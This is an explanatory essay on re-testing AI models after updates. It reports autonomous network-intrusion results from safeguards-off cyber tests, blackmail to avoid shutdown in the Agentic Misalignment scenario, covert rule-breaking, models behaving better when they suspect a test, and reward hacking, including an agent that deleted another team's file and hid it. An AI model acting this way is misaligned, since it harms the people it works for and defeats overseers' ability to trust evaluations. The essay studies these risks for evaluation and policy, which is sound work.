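Suppose a firm relies on a report that AI models can't break into networks like its own, and then a developer releases a new model. If the report no longer holds, a break-in would cost the firm £10 million. Extra defences that would prevent the break-in cost £200,000. The defences are worth buying if

chance of a break-in × £10,000,000 > £200,000

which is true whenever the chance is above 2%. The firm should therefore buy them unless it is at least 98% sure that no break-in will happen.

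The same arithmetic applies to a warning. If an old test found that an agent leaked confidential emails, and a leak would cost £10 million, the firm should want to be 98% sure that the fault has gone before it lets the agent save £200,000 of staff time. Whether the old result was a warning or a reassurance, wrongly assuming safety is the more expensive mistake. So when the possible harm is large and hard to reverse, it makes sense to keep an old warning until there is good evidence against it, and to stop relying on an old reassurance as soon as the system changes in a way that matters. This asymmetry disappears if keeping the agent out would also cost £10 million.

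### A reassurance about hacking

OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that GPT-5.6 Sol and the related model Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but could not autonomously carry out complete attacks against hardened targets. It therefore rated Sol "High" for cyber capability rather than "Critical", its top level.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested GPT-5.6 Sol and two successors on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The table adds times and costs from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

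| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier test networks, but not into this one, and the models had no human help. The conditions still differed from a real attack in several ways, most of which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes:

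- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders.
- A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.
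- The models had no internet access.

If the set-up error affected all three models equally, it can't explain why one failed and two succeeded. But the error makes the result weaker evidence that the Astra models could get into a network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

OpenAI worded its reassurance correctly, since the statement named the models and the test result agrees with it. Shortening it to "AI can't attack hardened targets" would be a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and by mid-November the shortened version was false. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that progress in AI had changed the risk calculation for all organisations.

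### What a failed attempt can't rule out

Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated failure doesn't show that the model can't do the task. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It could also have failed by chance, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail 12 independent attempts in a row 54% of the time. Testers usually stop after a few attempts, but at that rate an attacker who made 50 would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

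An assurance that the old model was safe may also have been wrong before the update. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe vulnerabilities that came up when Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and devices. Anyone who had presumed that GPT-5.5 could not find such flaws was already mistaken.

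Tests with partial scores give earlier notice than a test that a model either solves or doesn't. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two generations on the same sets of challenges:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
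| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack through from planning to completion, suggests that it was closer to the necessary ability than its failures on Zero Energy alone might indicate. A reassurance is more useful when it includes such partial results, because readers can see how far the model still is from that ability.

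Small updates need checking as well. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about 64% less time and cost 61% less. An estimate based on GPT-6 Astra of how many attackers could afford such an attack would have needed revising for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Sometimes an updated model keeps the same name. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, completed it in 6 of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint also completed an industrial control network that no earlier model had completed.

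Forecasts of how long a safety margin will last go out of date too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could do reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose a model can handle tasks only a quarter as long as those that would worry a regulator. Two doublings would use up that margin. They would take 16 months on the first estimate but only about nine on the second, so a regulator who relied on the first and planned to test again after a year would be too late if the second was right.

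Safeguards can improve while capability rises. In OpenAI's own set of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, but the requests that Astra did not refuse reached a more capable model. These figures can't be combined with AISI's to estimate the risk from the public version, because AISI did not test the models with their safeguards on.

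### Testing an old warning again

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The percentages show that models from several developers could behave this way, but they don't estimate how often it would happen in real use.

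Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, so it would be wrong to quote the 96% as if it described current Claude models. It is harder to tell whether the newer models are also safer outside the evaluation, because the rate can fall through training, through models recognizing the test, or both.

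Training on similar scenarios can teach a model what to do in stories about executives and affairs without changing what it does elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence of this. When they trained a model on prompts very similar to the evaluation, it blackmailed less often but did no better on a separate set of alignment tests. They got better results by training on examples that explained the reasons for behaving well. A re-test should therefore include scenarios that the developer has not used in training and that put the same conflict in a different setting, such as a hospital rota or a shipping dispute. If the rate is 0% on the old scenarios and 12% on the new ones, the model has mostly learned how to behave in scenarios like the old ones.

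### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well because it has worked out that nobody will be harmed. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model's stated conclusion may not match whatever drives its behaviour, but a gap this large makes any later fall in the rate hard to interpret. The measured rate is a mixture:

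measured rate = r × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − r) × rate when it does not

Here r is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Suppose a model has Claude Opus 4's two rates and r is 20%. The measured blackmail rate is 0.2 × 6.5% + 0.8 × 55.1%, or about 45%. If its successor has the same two rates but r rises to 90%, the measured rate falls to about 11%. The successor looks four times safer, even though it would blackmail just as often in situations it believed were real.

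Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) shows how researchers can investigate whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected a test, and it tended to behave unusually well after saying so. Researchers then suppressed the patterns inside the model that were linked to recognising tests. Misbehaviour rose in some cases, but generally not above the level of earlier models. Anthropic concluded that recognition explained some of the improvement, but not most of it. This experiment provides better evidence than a low misbehaviour score alone, although it depends on the researchers having found the right patterns.

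In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reached a similar conclusion about other models. Anti-scheming training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of runs to 0.4%, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove such remarks, the amount of covert behaviour changed. The models therefore behaved well partly because they recognised that they might be under evaluation.

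If an old model did not misbehave in a crude test that it failed to recognise, that result may be more informative than the same result from a more capable successor, which may have recognised the test. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, or examine records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. Neither method is complete, since a capable model may find flaws in any invented setting and rare misbehaviour may not appear in the records that testers examine.

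### Another developer's model

A lower rate in Claude models is also no reason to drop the warning about other developers' models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it.

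| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rate fell by about 70% from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5, but that didn't help customers who used Grok 4.7. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Small gaps could be due to chance, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%.

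A good result on cheating does not carry over to other risks either. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A firm whose agent reads emails from strangers might therefore prefer a different model than a firm whose agent works alone on internal code.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but a model could still recognise the general style of the scenarios. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

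Comparing results from different testers can give a false impression of a trend. In June 2026, METR (2026) found a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, but the two groups used different tasks, and METR thinks the prompts in a harness can affect how often a model cheats. Running GPT-6.2 Sol on METR's tasks would show how much of the change came from the model.

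Cheating can also spoil tests of dangerous abilities. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. A re-test of an updated model could therefore overturn an earlier safety result that still holds.

### Who has to test again, and when

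Regulators and developers have written rules on testing after updates, and these reflect different presumptions about a system that nobody has re-tested.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who sign must assess such a model before they release it in the EU, and run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based for example on time, computing power or stage of development.

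Signatories can reuse evidence and skip some steps, including independent outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. In outline, three things must be true:

- The new model creates no materially different route to serious harm.
- It scores no higher than the old model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no other change, for instance in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

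This route would not have worked for GPT-6 Astra's cyber risk with GPT-5.6 Sol as the comparison, because Astra scored far higher on Irregular's tests. The last condition is weaker, because a developer may know of no change in a model's tendencies only because it hasn't looked for one. Quick capability benchmarks won't show that a model has become more willing to cheat.

The code also requires signatories to update their report to the EU's AI Office if something after release, such as further training or access to new tools, materially undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. They must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the risks have not changed.

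In the US, medical device manufacturers normally need a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain changes in advance, provided the device keeps its intended use. In its guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to list the changes, specify how they will test each one, and assess the risks.

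Suppose a company plans to retrain its collapsed-lung detection software every six months. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of X-rays. The company can release a version that meets this threshold without a new application, but the plan doesn't allow it to release one that falls short. This is similar to setting verdicts before re-testing an agent, but with legal consequences. Such a plan works best for narrow products whose manufacturer controls every update. A company that builds a device on another firm's closed chatbot would struggle to write one because it may not know what has changed.

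Developers' own frameworks have moved away from requiring new tests after a fixed increase in computing power. Early versions measured the increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's threshold in 2023 was a twofold increase, while in 2024 Anthropic's was fourfold and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Anthropic also called for new tests after six months' worth of later improvements, and Google DeepMind after three months' worth. The spread suggests that the developers had no firm basis for these numbers.

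OpenAI's current thresholds describe what a model can do. A model reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level, a cautious presumption because it requires evidence of safety. OpenAI also reassessed the next point release, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes new evaluations for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

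| Rule | What triggers new testing | What it presumes about an untested update |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A new model, a material change or a date | Old evidence carries over only if the model meets the "similarly safe or safer" conditions |
| FDA change control plan | A planned change to the device | The change is acceptable only once it passes the agreed tests |
| FDA rules without a plan | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | Significant changes need a new authorisation |
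| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability | A high level applies if OpenAI can't rule it out |
| Early company rules on compute and time | A set rise in effective compute, or a set period | Smaller or sooner changes leave the old result standing |

The triggers matter most for updates that don't look like new models. Suppose a developer leaves a model's weights alone but gives it a web browser and ten times the token budget. Its training compute hasn't changed, so a compute trigger wouldn't apply, and a six-month timer might have five months left. The EU code covers the update if the change is material, and the FDA's rules cover it only if the product is a medical device. A capability threshold helps only if someone tests the model with its new tools.

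A customer may not hear about such a change. None of these rules gives a hospital or a bank the right to test an update before its staff use it. Either can ask for that right in its contract, along with notice of changes to the model, tools or safeguards, and access to the old version until it finishes its own tests.
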